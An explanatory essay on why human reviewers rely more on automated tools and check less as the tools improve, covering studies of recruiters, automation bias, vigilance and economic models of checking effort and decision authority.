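# Why reviewers hand their judgement to automated tools as the tools improve, and what slows it

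## Reviewing a tool's work: terms and measures

Software now does the first pass on much skilled work, and a person, here called a *reviewer*, must then accept, change or reject what it proposes. For example, a programmer approves code that a language model wrote, or a radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked a suspicious spot. Employers and lawmakers count on reviewers to stop the tool's mistakes, but reviewers tend to check less as a tool improves or as they grow used to it. Unless something counters this *drift toward reliance*, the tool's proposals in effect become the final decisions.

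In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software engineering job. They had to judge only mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an OECD survey that had also tested their mathematics, so every decision had a known right answer. One group of recruiters worked alone throughout. The others reviewed four applications alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation with each remaining one. The algorithm was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and the recruiters knew its accuracy in advance. The web page logged their clicks, so Dell'Acqua could see which parts of a CV a recruiter had opened and how long each decision took.

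The recruiters whose algorithm was 85% accurate judged applicants less accurately than those whose algorithm was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on each CV and were more willing to accept the algorithm's recommendation unchanged. Dell'Acqua argues that checking takes effort, and people have less reason to make that effort when the tool is better.

### Trust and reliance

*Reliance* means acting on the tool's output. A recruiter who calls an applicant because the algorithm recommended it has relied on the algorithm, even if she doesn't trust it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to use only if circumstances allow.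 For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on.

People may also follow recommendations they rate as poor. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people, recruited online and mostly with little hiring experience, had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Four of the five were equally qualified, two of them White and two from another racial group. Without recommendations, participants chose the two groups at similar rates. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Milder bias in the recommendations produced a milder shift. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only the other group, so a trust survey would have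 been a bad guide to their behaviour.

*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) describes overreliance as accepting incorrect AI outputs. Taken literally, that includes errors the reviewer had no means of discovering, and it seems odd to blame those on reliance. It is more useful to define overreliance narrowly, as accepting a tool's incorrect output when the reviewer could have discovered the error. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits this definition, in which a programmer accepts code with a security hole despite having the expertise to spot it.

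People also err by refusing good advice. Lee and See mention paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. Researchers call this underreliance or disuse, and it can't be detected by measuring only excessive acceptance.

### Two kinds of error, and two explanations

Suppose a program highlights doubtful claims in CVs. If it highlights a genuine degree and the recruiter rejects the applicant without checking further, she makes an *error of commission* by following wrong advice. If it leaves a forged degree unmarked and she misses it, she makes an *error of omission* by failing to act because the tool raised no alarm. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew made an error of omission. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it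 ran aground. Omissions are hard to count because a log of accepted and rejected proposals has no entry for a proposal that the tool should have made but didn't.

Two terms describe how reviewers come to make such errors. *Automation bias* means giving an automated suggestion more weight than the other evidence warrants. *Complacency* means monitoring a tool less closely when it has usually been right. A recruiter shows automation bias if she reads a CV, sees weak mathematics and still interviews the applicant because the algorithm recommended it. If she never opens the CV, she may be complacent, or she may have reasonably decided that opening it is not worth her time.

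Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are distinct. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) noted that researchers had usually treated them separately, and proposed a single model of both, centred on attention. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the terms interchangeably, but acknowledges that other researchers attribute them to different causes. The distinction still seems useful in practice, because getting the complacent recruiter to open the CV might fix her problem but would not help the one who has already read it.

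### Four outcomes and the trouble with approval rates

When a proposal is simply right or wrong, and the reviewer simply accepts or rejects it, a review can end in four ways.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Correct acceptance | Wrongful override |
| **Tool is wrong** | Escaped error | Caught error |

Organisations most easily see the *approval rate*, the share of proposals that reviewers accept, whether the proposals are right or wrong. It adds together the two cells of the left-hand column, so it is the wrong measure of whether reviewers are checking.

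If 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects those 20 and approves 98%. A reviewer who rejects 20 proposals at random, perhaps to look diligent, also approves 98%, but she catches 0.4 of an error on average, and about two times in three she catches none. The table also includes a reviewer who approves everything and one who is suspicious but fairly perceptive, and it assumes that rejecting a proposal means adopting the opposite answer.

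| Reviewer | Approval rate | Errors caught (of 20) | Right proposals rejected (of 980) | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 98% | 0.4 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Suspicious | 92.5% | 15 | 60 | 65 |

The random reviewer leaves nearly twice as many wrong results as no review at all. The suspicious reviewer leaves even more, although she catches three quarters of the errors. She stops 15 errors but makes 60 wrongful overrides, so she is better than no review if an escaped error does more than four times the damage of a wrongful override. That could easily be true in medicine or aviation.

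Judging reviewers therefore requires two more measures. The *catch rate* is the share of the tool's errors that reviewers stop, which is 75% for the suspicious reviewer and averages 2% for the random one. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of right proposals that reviewers reject, which is about 6% for the suspicious reviewer and about 2% for the random one. Either rate alone is misleading, because a reviewer who rejects every proposal has a perfect catch rate and one who accepts every proposal has no wrongful overrides.

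The catch rate is the measure people usually want, and it is the hardest to obtain. Counting escaped errors requires knowing which accepted proposals were wrong, and outside an experiment nobody has a list of the correct answers. An organisation can have experts re-examine a sample of accepted cases, or it can add known errors to the workload (*planted errors*) and count how many the reviewers stop. The second method is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones.

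As a tool improves, it also becomes harder to measure whether its reviewers still catch errors. If 1,000 proposals contain 20 errors and a reviewer stops 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 51% to 91%. If the tool made one-twentieth as many errors, the same number of proposals would contain only one error with which to measure her catch rate.

### Time spent and switching after advice

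Time and clicks are easy to record, even when the correct answers are unknown. They are much better evidence that a check did not happen than that it did. A recruiter who never opened the education section cannot have used it in her decision, but if she kept it open for two minutes, she may have been studying it or answering an email. A fast review is also hard to interpret, because an expert can be both quick and right.

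Researchers can also ask reviewers for their own answer first, then show them the tool's and let them revise. This helps because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a person who agrees with the tool may have reached the same conclusion without it. The usual measure is the *switch fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements with the system in which people switched to its answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves toward the tool's answer as a share of the initial gap between the two. Someone who first estimates 100, sees the tool's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

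The switch fraction shows how much a tool influences a reviewer, but not whether that influence helps. Two reviewers might each disagree with a tool in 100 yes-or-no cases, with the tool right in 60 and the reviewer right in 40. The first reviewer switches to the tool's answer in 50 of the 60 cases where the tool is right and in none of the other 40. The second switches in 20 of the 60 and in 30 of the 40. Both have a switch fraction of 50%, but the first gains 50 correct answers and the second has a net loss of ten.

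To separate them, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and several other recent studies use two measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches to the tool's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. The first reviewer scores 83% on relative AI reliance and 100% on relative self-reliance, and the second scores 33% and 25%.

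These measures leave out cases where the person's first answer and the advice are both wrong, even though mistakes shared by reviewer and tool are the kind that review fails to catch. They also require people to commit to an answer before seeing the tool's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate, and 20 of them used some version of this procedure. In much real review, the tool's answer is on the screen from the start. Because people in these experiments have already done the work once, the results may well understate how much an ordinary reviewer relies on the tool.

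All of these measures suit yes-or-no advice better than a ten-page draft from a language model. A reviewer may keep the draft's structure, correct two facts and overlook a third, which "approved" describes poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the text before and after editing, sentence by sentence or paragraph by paragraph. This shows how much of the draft the reviewer kept, but a reviewer should keep much of a good draft. There is also no catch rate to measure when a question has more than one defensible answer, as with the equally qualified candidates in the study by Wilson and colleagues.

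### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

Most of these worries are older than machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about the control rooms of industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

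Taking over is difficult for someone who has only been watching. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. One who is out of practice may make it oscillate around the target, and then he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own control is clumsy. His knowledge of how the process behaves fades with disuse. He also lacks a feel for its current state, which operators of manual plants got by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Yet when he takes over, something has probably already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would not have. Later writers call this loss of skill *deskilling*.

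Bainbridge's point about monitoring bears most directly on review. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions one at a time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should count. Bainbridge thought this monitoring task impossible. Her argument applies with little change to anyone who reviews an AI system that is better than they are at the work.

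She was sceptical of easy fixes. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. Making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would destroy their trust in it. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

The paper is an argument and contains little data of its own. Much of the experimental work that followed came from aviation, where people had first used the word "complacency" for crews and controllers who assumed that all was well shortly before an accident. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. Experiments with AI advice multiplied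 from about 2020. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 of them, and in 20 the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, so Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who were doing something close to their normal job, are still rather unusual.

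## Why checking stops paying as the tool improves

A check takes the same effort whether or not the tool has made a mistake, but it is useful only when there is one. As mistakes get rarer, more of a reviewer's checks find nothing, and at some point a sensible reviewer stops checking.

### The checking threshold

Suppose a tool proposes an answer in each case and is wrong with probability e. The reviewer can accept the answer as it stands, or check it at a cost c, which covers her time and the tedium. If the answer is wrong, a check exposes the error with probability d, which is her catch rate when she checks. If an error escapes, she personally loses L, perhaps through rework or a reprimand. Checking saves her this loss only when the tool is wrong and she notices, so on average it saves her e·d·L. She checks only if

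e·d·L > c, which is the same as e > c / (d·L).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the *checking threshold*, the tool error rate below which a reviewer loses more by checking than they gain.

Suppose a check costs a reviewer $2 and catches 80% of errors, and each error that escapes costs her $50. Checking is worthwhile only if the tool is wrong more than 5% of the time, which is 2 / (0.8 × 50). If it is wrong 6% of the time, a check saves her $2.40 on average, so she checks. She misses a fifth of the errors, so 1.2% of cases end in an escaped error. If the tool improves and is wrong only 4% of the time, a check would save her just $1.60, so she stops checking. Every error now escapes, and the share of cases with an escaped error more than triples, from 1.2% to 4%, even though the tool makes a third fewer errors.

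Suppose also that each escaped error costs the organisation $200, and that the organisation pays for the checking. With the tool that is wrong 6% of the time, it pays $2 per case for the check and an average of $2.40 for escaped errors, or $4.40 in all. With the better tool, it pays nothing for checks but an average of $8 per case for escaped errors. The organisation would want the reviewer to keep checking until the error rate fell to 2 / (0.8 × 200), or 1.25%.

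| Tool error rate | Does she check? | Cases with an escaped error | Organisation's cost per case | Its cost if she always checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 2% | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| 6% | Yes | 1.2% | $4.40 | $4.40 |
| 4% | No | 4% | $8.00 | $3.60 |
| 2% | No | 2% | $4.00 | $2.80 |
| 1.25% | No | 1.25% | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 0.5% | No | 0.5% | $1.00 | $2.20 |

When the tool's error rate is between 1.25% and 5%, the reviewer sensibly skips checks that would have been worth making for the organisation. Above 5% she checks, as the organisation wants, and below 1.25% checking isn't worthwhile for either of them. The error rate has to fall to 2.2% before the organisation is as well off as it was at 6%.

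If the reviewer bore the full $200 loss, her threshold would also be 1.25% and the gap would disappear. Escaped errors would still rise from 0.25% of cases to 1.25% when she stopped checking at that threshold, but the money saved on checks would exactly cover the added losses. A rise in escaped errors therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are checking too little. In practice, few employees could bear the full loss, because an error such as a missed cancer costs more than someone on an ordinary salary can pay.

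This calculation assumes that checking never leads the reviewer to reject a right answer. If it sometimes does, checking is less worthwhile and both thresholds are higher. The calculation also depends heavily on two other assumptions, that she checks each case fully or not at all and that she knows how often the tool is wrong.

### Checking a little, and misjudging the tool

Real reviewers can skim, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this with a worker who chooses how many minutes to search a draft for an error. If there is an error, it takes five minutes to find on average, and the chance that she has still missed it falls exponentially as she searches. She stops when another minute of searching would save only a minute of work on average. By then, the probability that the draft still contains an error has fallen to a fixed level, which depends on how much work errors cause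 and how fast she finds them, but not on the tool. In Lijo's example, a missed error causes ten hours of work, an error she finds takes ten minutes to repair, and the fixed level is 0.85%. She searches for about 12 minutes if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and for less than a minute if it is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error.

In this model, escaped errors don't jump. As the tool improves, the work gets faster and escaped errors stay level until the worker stops checking altogether, and then they begin to fall. The sudden rise from 1.2% to 4% in the running example happens because checking there is all-or-nothing. The conflict of interest remains, though. Lijo's worker takes all ten hours into account. If she counted only a quarter of them, about 3.6% of drafts would go out with an error instead of 0.85%.

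Which model fits better presumably depends on the task, since a reviewer can read a contract more or less carefully, but a programmer either runs the tests or doesn't. Lijo tried the model out on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs drafted by a smaller model, some of which Lijo had given a wrong figure. The instructions said that looking up each of the nine figures would take three minutes and that a missed error would waste ten hours, so looking up everything was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When Lijo gave the true error rate as 2%, the reviewer looked up nothing in three quarters of the reviews. From 10% upwards, it always looked up everything. It made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, although a single lookup would have caught about a third of the errors. This is close to the simple threshold, but the reviewer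 only had to do the sum because its instructions included all the times, which people are rarely given.

The same experiment shows that reviewers who underestimate a tool's error rate can miss errors because they check too little. In one set of drafts, 30% contained an error. Reviews that had the true figure let no errors through. When Lijo gave the figure as 3%, most reviews looked up nothing, and a wrong number survived in 22.5% of briefs. Every review that looked up a line exposing the error fixed it, so errors survived only when reviews didn't look up those lines.

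Overestimating a tool also does more harm than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks the tool errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of her own time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does wastes only about seven minutes. (Both figures assume a tool bad enough that the worker still does some checking.)

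In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a model in which workers divide limited time among projects. More effort on a project raises its chance of success but leaves time for fewer projects. If workers judge the AI correctly, a more capable AI always raises their total output. If they overrate it, they cut their effort too quickly, and over some range output falls as the AI improves. Workers who underrate it still benefit from improvements, but more slowly.

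A better tool can therefore do harm either because the reviewer has too little at stake or because she overestimates its accuracy. Even a reviewer who bore the full $200 in the running example would stop checking a tool that was wrong 4% of the time if she believed the error rate was 1%. Measuring the true rate takes work, because an organisation would need to audit 239 cases and find no errors to be 95% confident that a tool is wrong less than 1.25% of the time.

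### Who has the final say

So far the person has had the final decision. An employer could instead let the AI decide and keep the person as a back-up. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) compares how the two arrangements affect the person's effort.

In their model, an employer has to pick one of several projects, and a blind choice would be worse than doing nothing. The best project for the employer is worth B to the employer and βb to the employee. The employee's favourite is a different project, worth b to her and αB to the employer. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and values near 1 mean that the two sides largely agree. (A truck driver who wants to route a delivery through a friend's town has a fairly low α.) With probability E, the AI works out what every project is worth to each side, and otherwise it provides no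 information. The employee works this out with probability x, where x is her effort, and the burden of that effort on her, g(x), rises more and more steeply.

If she has the final say and knows the payoffs, she picks her favourite and gets b. If she doesn't know them, she takes the AI's suggestion when there is one, which on average is worth βEb to her. Effort gains her only the difference between the two, so she works up to the point where

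(1 − βE)b = g′(x),

with g′(x) being the cost of slightly more effort. If the AI has the final say, her knowledge matters only when the AI has found nothing. She then works up to the point where

(1 − E)b = g′(x).

Both left-hand sides shrink as E grows, so a better AI reduces her effort whether she or the AI decides. Because β is at most 1, she never works harder when the AI decides than when she decides herself.

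A special case shows how much this can matter. Let the employee's favourite project also be the employer's (α = 1), let b = 1, and let effort cost her x²/2, which is the authors' cost function with its curvature parameter γ set to 1. When the AI has the final say, she chooses x = 1 − E. The AI finds the right project with probability E, and when it fails she has found it with probability 1 − E. The employer's payoff, as a share of B, is therefore

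E + (1 − E)².

The employer's payoff is 1 when there is no AI, falls to 0.75 at E = 0.5, and returns to 1 only when the AI is perfect. If the AI finds the right project nine times in ten, the payoff is 0.91, so the employer would do better without the AI.

These numbers are not necessarily typical. With b = 1, an employee working alone always finds the right project, so an AI can't improve the result and may worsen it. If b is 0.5, she finds it half the time, and the employer's payoff becomes E + 0.5(1 − E)², which never falls as the AI improves. The model also assumes that she chooses her effort before she learns whether the AI has an answer. A hiring manager who could see that the software had no recommendation would start reading CVs then. The model fits better where the tool always produces an answer and doesn't indicate which answers are bad.

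Athey and her co-authors sort AI systems into four types, according to who should decide and whether the employer would want the best AI available.

| | Employer wants a better AI | Employer prefers a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI has the final say** | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| **Employee has the final say** | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

*Replacement AI* is nearly perfect, and the employer eventually wants to do without people. *Augmentation AI* is fairly weak and assists employees who share the employer's aims and work about as hard however good the AI is.

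The right-hand column has two stranger designs, *unreliable AI* and *antagonistic AI*. An employer would choose unreliable AI when the AI is good, employees' aims are rather different from the employer's, and their effort still matters in cases where the AI finds nothing. If that effort falls sharply as the AI improves, the employer does best to install a less capable AI than it could have had. Antagonistic AI suits an employer whose staff share its aims but easily let their effort drop. The employer leaves the decision to them and biases the AI towards choices they dislike, so that they put in the work to avoid those choices. For example, a rota program could give everyone Sunday shifts unless they drew up a rota themselves.

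### Dell'Acqua's model of a recruiter

The paper by Athey and her co-authors contains no data. Dell'Acqua took up the idea that AI quality and human effort are substitutes, built a model closer to ordinary review, and then ran an experiment with recruiters.

In the model, a job candidate is either good or bad, and a machine gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score high and bad ones low. The machine's precision, a, determines how strong this tendency is: scores follow the density a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for bad ones. At a = 1 the scores are pure noise, and as a grows they approach perfect accuracy. If a share p of all candidates is good, then by Bayes' rule a candidate with score s is good with probability

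p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)].

The recruiter earns 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. She can also investigate a candidate and learn the truth for certain, but the effort reduces her payoff by k, which is less than one half. Investigating is worthwhile only if the probability above lies between k and 1 − k. Outside that range, the score is convincing enough for her to follow it. A more precise machine gives more convincing scores, so she investigates fewer candidates.

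If the machine is useless, she investigates everyone (unless nearly all candidates are good or nearly all are bad) and makes no mistakes. She also makes none if the machine is perfect, though she then investigates nobody. With any machine in between, she sometimes follows a convincing score that is wrong. Her accuracy therefore falls and then rises as the machine gets more precise. The change is gradual, without the sudden jump in the running example, because the clearest cases are the first ones she stops checking.

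The left arm of the U exists because effort in the model always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic and says that imperfect effort would turn the U into a J, but does not calculate how deep the dip would be. The table calculates it with half the candidates good and k set at 0.1. It compares perfect effort with effort that gives the recruiter an answer of her own that is right 72% of the time, which is about how often recruiters without a tool were right in the experiment.

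| Accuracy of the machine alone | Final accuracy if effort is perfect | Final accuracy if effort is right 72% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (noise) | 100% | 72% |
| 75% | 99.0% | 79% |
| 85% | 98.4% | 87% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 75% machine does slightly better than the 85% one with perfect effort but eight percentage points worse with realistic effort, and the dip almost disappears. The model can explain why a weaker tool might be better only if people who make an effort are much more accurate than these recruiters were.

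Dell'Acqua also proves that recruiters who underrate the machine always make better decisions. The proof relies on the same assumption, because distrust is harmless only if the extra effort it prompts never leads recruiters to a wrong judgement.

### The recruiter experiment and later evidence

The experiment found a small advantage for the weaker tool. Working alone, recruiters made the right interview decision 72.3% of the time. The 75% tool raised this by about 3.1 percentage points and the 85% tool by about 2.1. The difference between the tools could easily be chance (p is about 0.5), and only the weaker tool's improvement over no tool was statistically significant.

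The result that attracted attention comes from a 10-point measure that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, so that a confident mistake scores worst. Recruiters without a tool averaged 7.08. The weaker tool added 0.29 and the stronger one 0.08, and the p-value for the difference was between 0.05 and 0.06. Dell'Acqua had registered both measures in advance, but the evidence is still borderline, and the groups had about 40 recruiters each after 19 were excluded for failing an attention check.

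The evidence on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 30 seconds on each application, against 19 seconds for those with the 85% tool and 20 seconds for those with none. The weaker tool therefore seems to have increased effort more than the better tool reduced it, which doesn't quite match the paper's title. It also doesn't fit the model, in which recruiters with no useful tool should work hardest. Clicks per application barely differed between the groups, at roughly eight, so recruiters with the weaker tool spent the extra ten seconds thinking about the CV rather than opening more of it.

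Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker tool's advantage to experienced recruiters. Among the 72% who said they had considerable experience, the weaker tool added 0.29 to the 10-point score, compared with 0.12 among the rest. The 0.12 estimate has a standard error of 0.27, so the two groups may not have differed. Experienced people may be more willing to depart from a tool's advice, which would also explain why they gained less from the perfect tool.

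Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that the recruiters with the 85% tool relied on it too little, since they were right about 74% of the time and would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. He also objects that the two groups read descriptions of their tools that differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. The better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that the wording mattered more than the numbers and doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. The wording may well have mattered, but vendors also praise good tools highly, so pairing a higher accuracy figure with a more favourable description is not entirely artificial.

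No direct replication seems to have appeared. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports the most informative later test. The researchers paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They measured how often people reached the right verdict at each level of that estimate. They wanted to know whether a designer should ever blur the estimates, for instance by showing 70% for a mix of statements that the AI rated at 50% and 90%.

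People were less accurate when the AI's estimate was 70% than they were on average at 50% and 90% (the curve is convex), so they did best when they saw the exact estimate rather than a blurred one. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Athey and Dell'Acqua would expect, but the loss was too small to outweigh the benefit of better information. In a much more demanding test than the recruiter experiment had to pass, Agarwal and colleagues then used the curve to predict how accurate people would be under five different arrangements and tried all five in a second experiment. Each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

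That study does not settle the matter, because its participants were not professionals and it varied the AI's confidence in a particular statement rather than the overall quality of the tool. People might respond differently after being told that they have an excellent tool. Dell'Acqua cites some indirect evidence from real work, a study of restaurant inspections by Glaeser and colleagues. Using an algorithm improved results there, but a more sophisticated algorithm brought no further benefit. Reduced effort could explain that, but so could several other things. There is good evidence that people try less hard when a tool looks better. It is much less clear that the drop in effort is often large enough for a better tool to produce worse results overall.

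### When the person could do the job herself

A reviewer can often ignore the tool and do the work by hand, an option the checking threshold leaves out. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes it. In the paper's model, a worker can do a task manually, accept an AI's result without checking it, or check the result and redo the task if she finds an error. Workers differ in how much effort the task takes them and how well they detect the AI's errors.

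In the basic model, the worker always delegates all of her tasks or none, because her gain from delegating is proportional to how much she delegates. A tiny change in her ability or the AI's can therefore make her switch from one way of working to another. If heavy delegation has extra drawbacks, the switch becomes gradual, but the general pattern stays the same.

A better AI can then make things worse. In the paper's illustrative example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. A fast worker spends 1 unit of effort doing the task by hand. If she is so bad at spotting the AI's errors that checking is pointless, handing over the task would save her that 1 unit but lose her 1.4 units (10% of 14) through extra failures, so she does it by hand.

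Now the AI's success rate rises to 70%. Delegating still saves her 1 unit of effort, but she loses only 0.7 units from the extra failures, so she delegates. The institution now has an unchecked AI that is right 70% of the time in place of a worker who was right 75% of the time. It loses 1.3 units from the extra failures and gains only 0.3 from the effort she saves.

As in the running example, the harm comes from the difference between what the worker and the institution have at stake, not from anyone's misjudgment. Huang and colleagues note that it cannot occur when the worker and the institution have the same interests. In their model, the damage is concentrated among people who are good at the job and bad at checking. Slow workers who check well gain the most from AI. The model also implies that a little training in checking can backfire, because it may tempt someone to stop working by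 hand before she checks well enough to make up for the AI's mistakes.

The paper illustrates how to fit the model to data with one clinician, who read 38 chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right in 17 cases without the AI and 15 with it, and the AI alone was right in 14. With the AI, the average time per case fell from 173 seconds to 117. The model describes this pattern of faster but slightly less accurate readings, but a difference of two cases is no evidence for it, and the paper doesn't present the example as a test.

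### Making the tool worse on purpose

If a better tool can lower the quality of decisions, an employer might consider buying a worse one. In the running example, each case costs the organisation $8.00 at an error rate of 4%. If the error rate were just over 5%, the reviewer would start checking again and the cost would fall to about $4.00. But a worse tool saves money only if the current tool's error rate is between 2% and 5%. Below 2%, each case already costs less than $4.00 without any checks.

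Even where weakening the tool saves money, it is better to get the reviewer to check the original tool. If she checked the 4% tool, the cost would fall to $3.60, and the organisation would only need to raise her loss from an escaped error from $50 to a little over $62.50 to make her do so. Weakening the tool also adds errors that she will sometimes miss, and, as Bainbridge objected, operators lose trust in a machine that fails more often.

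Raising the reviewer's stake becomes harder as the tool improves, because the loss she must face, c / (d·e), doubles every time the error rate halves. This is manageable when an escaped error costs $200, since the organisation no longer wants her to check once the error rate falls below 1.25%. If an escaped error cost $20,000, the organisation would want checks down to an error rate of 0.0125%, where she would have to stand to lose the full $20,000.

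Paying her for right answers costs the organisation more than penalising wrong ones. To make her check the tool with a 4% error rate, it would have to offer a bonus of $62.50 for every case that ended correctly. About 99% of cases would, so it would spend about $62 per case to prevent $6.40 worth of escaped errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this. If workers can't be fined and their pay is a linear function of the number of right answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the tool's error rate. More elaborate formulas based on accuracy may slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

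Yin and his co-authors were generalising a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational firm may delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Each choice can be rational even when a good AI with an attentive reviewer would give the best results, because attention has become too expensive.

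A more attractive option, mentioned in the same summary, is an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the tool in the running example is still wrong in 4% of all cases, but its errors all fall within a recognisable fifth of the cases. It is wrong in 20% of those cases, which is above the reviewer's 5% threshold, so she checks them and accepts the rest. The organisation's cost falls from $8.00 per case to $2.00, although the tool makes just as many errors and the reviewer has no more at stake than before.

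## Why reviewers stop noticing errors

A reviewer who stops at the checking threshold misses errors because she has decided that looking for them isn't worth the effort. Other reviewers do look, and would lose a lot by missing an error, but still miss some they could have caught. Their attention may fade, or they may have met so few errors that they need a lot of convincing before they report one. Seeing the tool's answer may also shift their own towards it, and when they disagree with the tool, they may doubt themselves rather than the tool.

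### Fading attention

Research on vigilance going back to Norman Mackworth's in the 1940s shows that the longer people watch for rare, unpredictable signals, the worse they get at picking them out. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* adds that operators also relax because their machines are so reliable. People who work with systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. This complacency is separate from the effect of a long watch, which would wear down even an operator who expected trouble.

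People's minds also wander when they monitor automation. The 2018 experiment reported in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found no difference in mind wandering between more and less reliable automation. This suggests that people don't let their thoughts drift only because they have judged the machine to be safe, since they would then have drifted more with the more reliable one. However, the experiment may have missed a modest difference.

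People monitor automation less well when they have other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. This makes sense, because manual tasks stop if nobody attends to them, while the automated one carries on. A programmer with a deadline for her own work may give AI-written code only the attention she has left.

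Findings about vigilance apply less directly to reviewing documents or images. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in the classic experiments appeared only briefly, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A reviewer whose mind wanders can look again if she notices that it wandered.

### Rare errors

A better tool makes fewer errors, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and usually study it with visual searches. In a simulated baggage check by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that drivers are less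 likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

Most of the evidence suggests that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to report them but hardly any worse at seeing them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's *sensitivity*, which is how well they can tell targets from everything else, hardly changed. Their *criterion*, which is how much evidence they need before they report a target, rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

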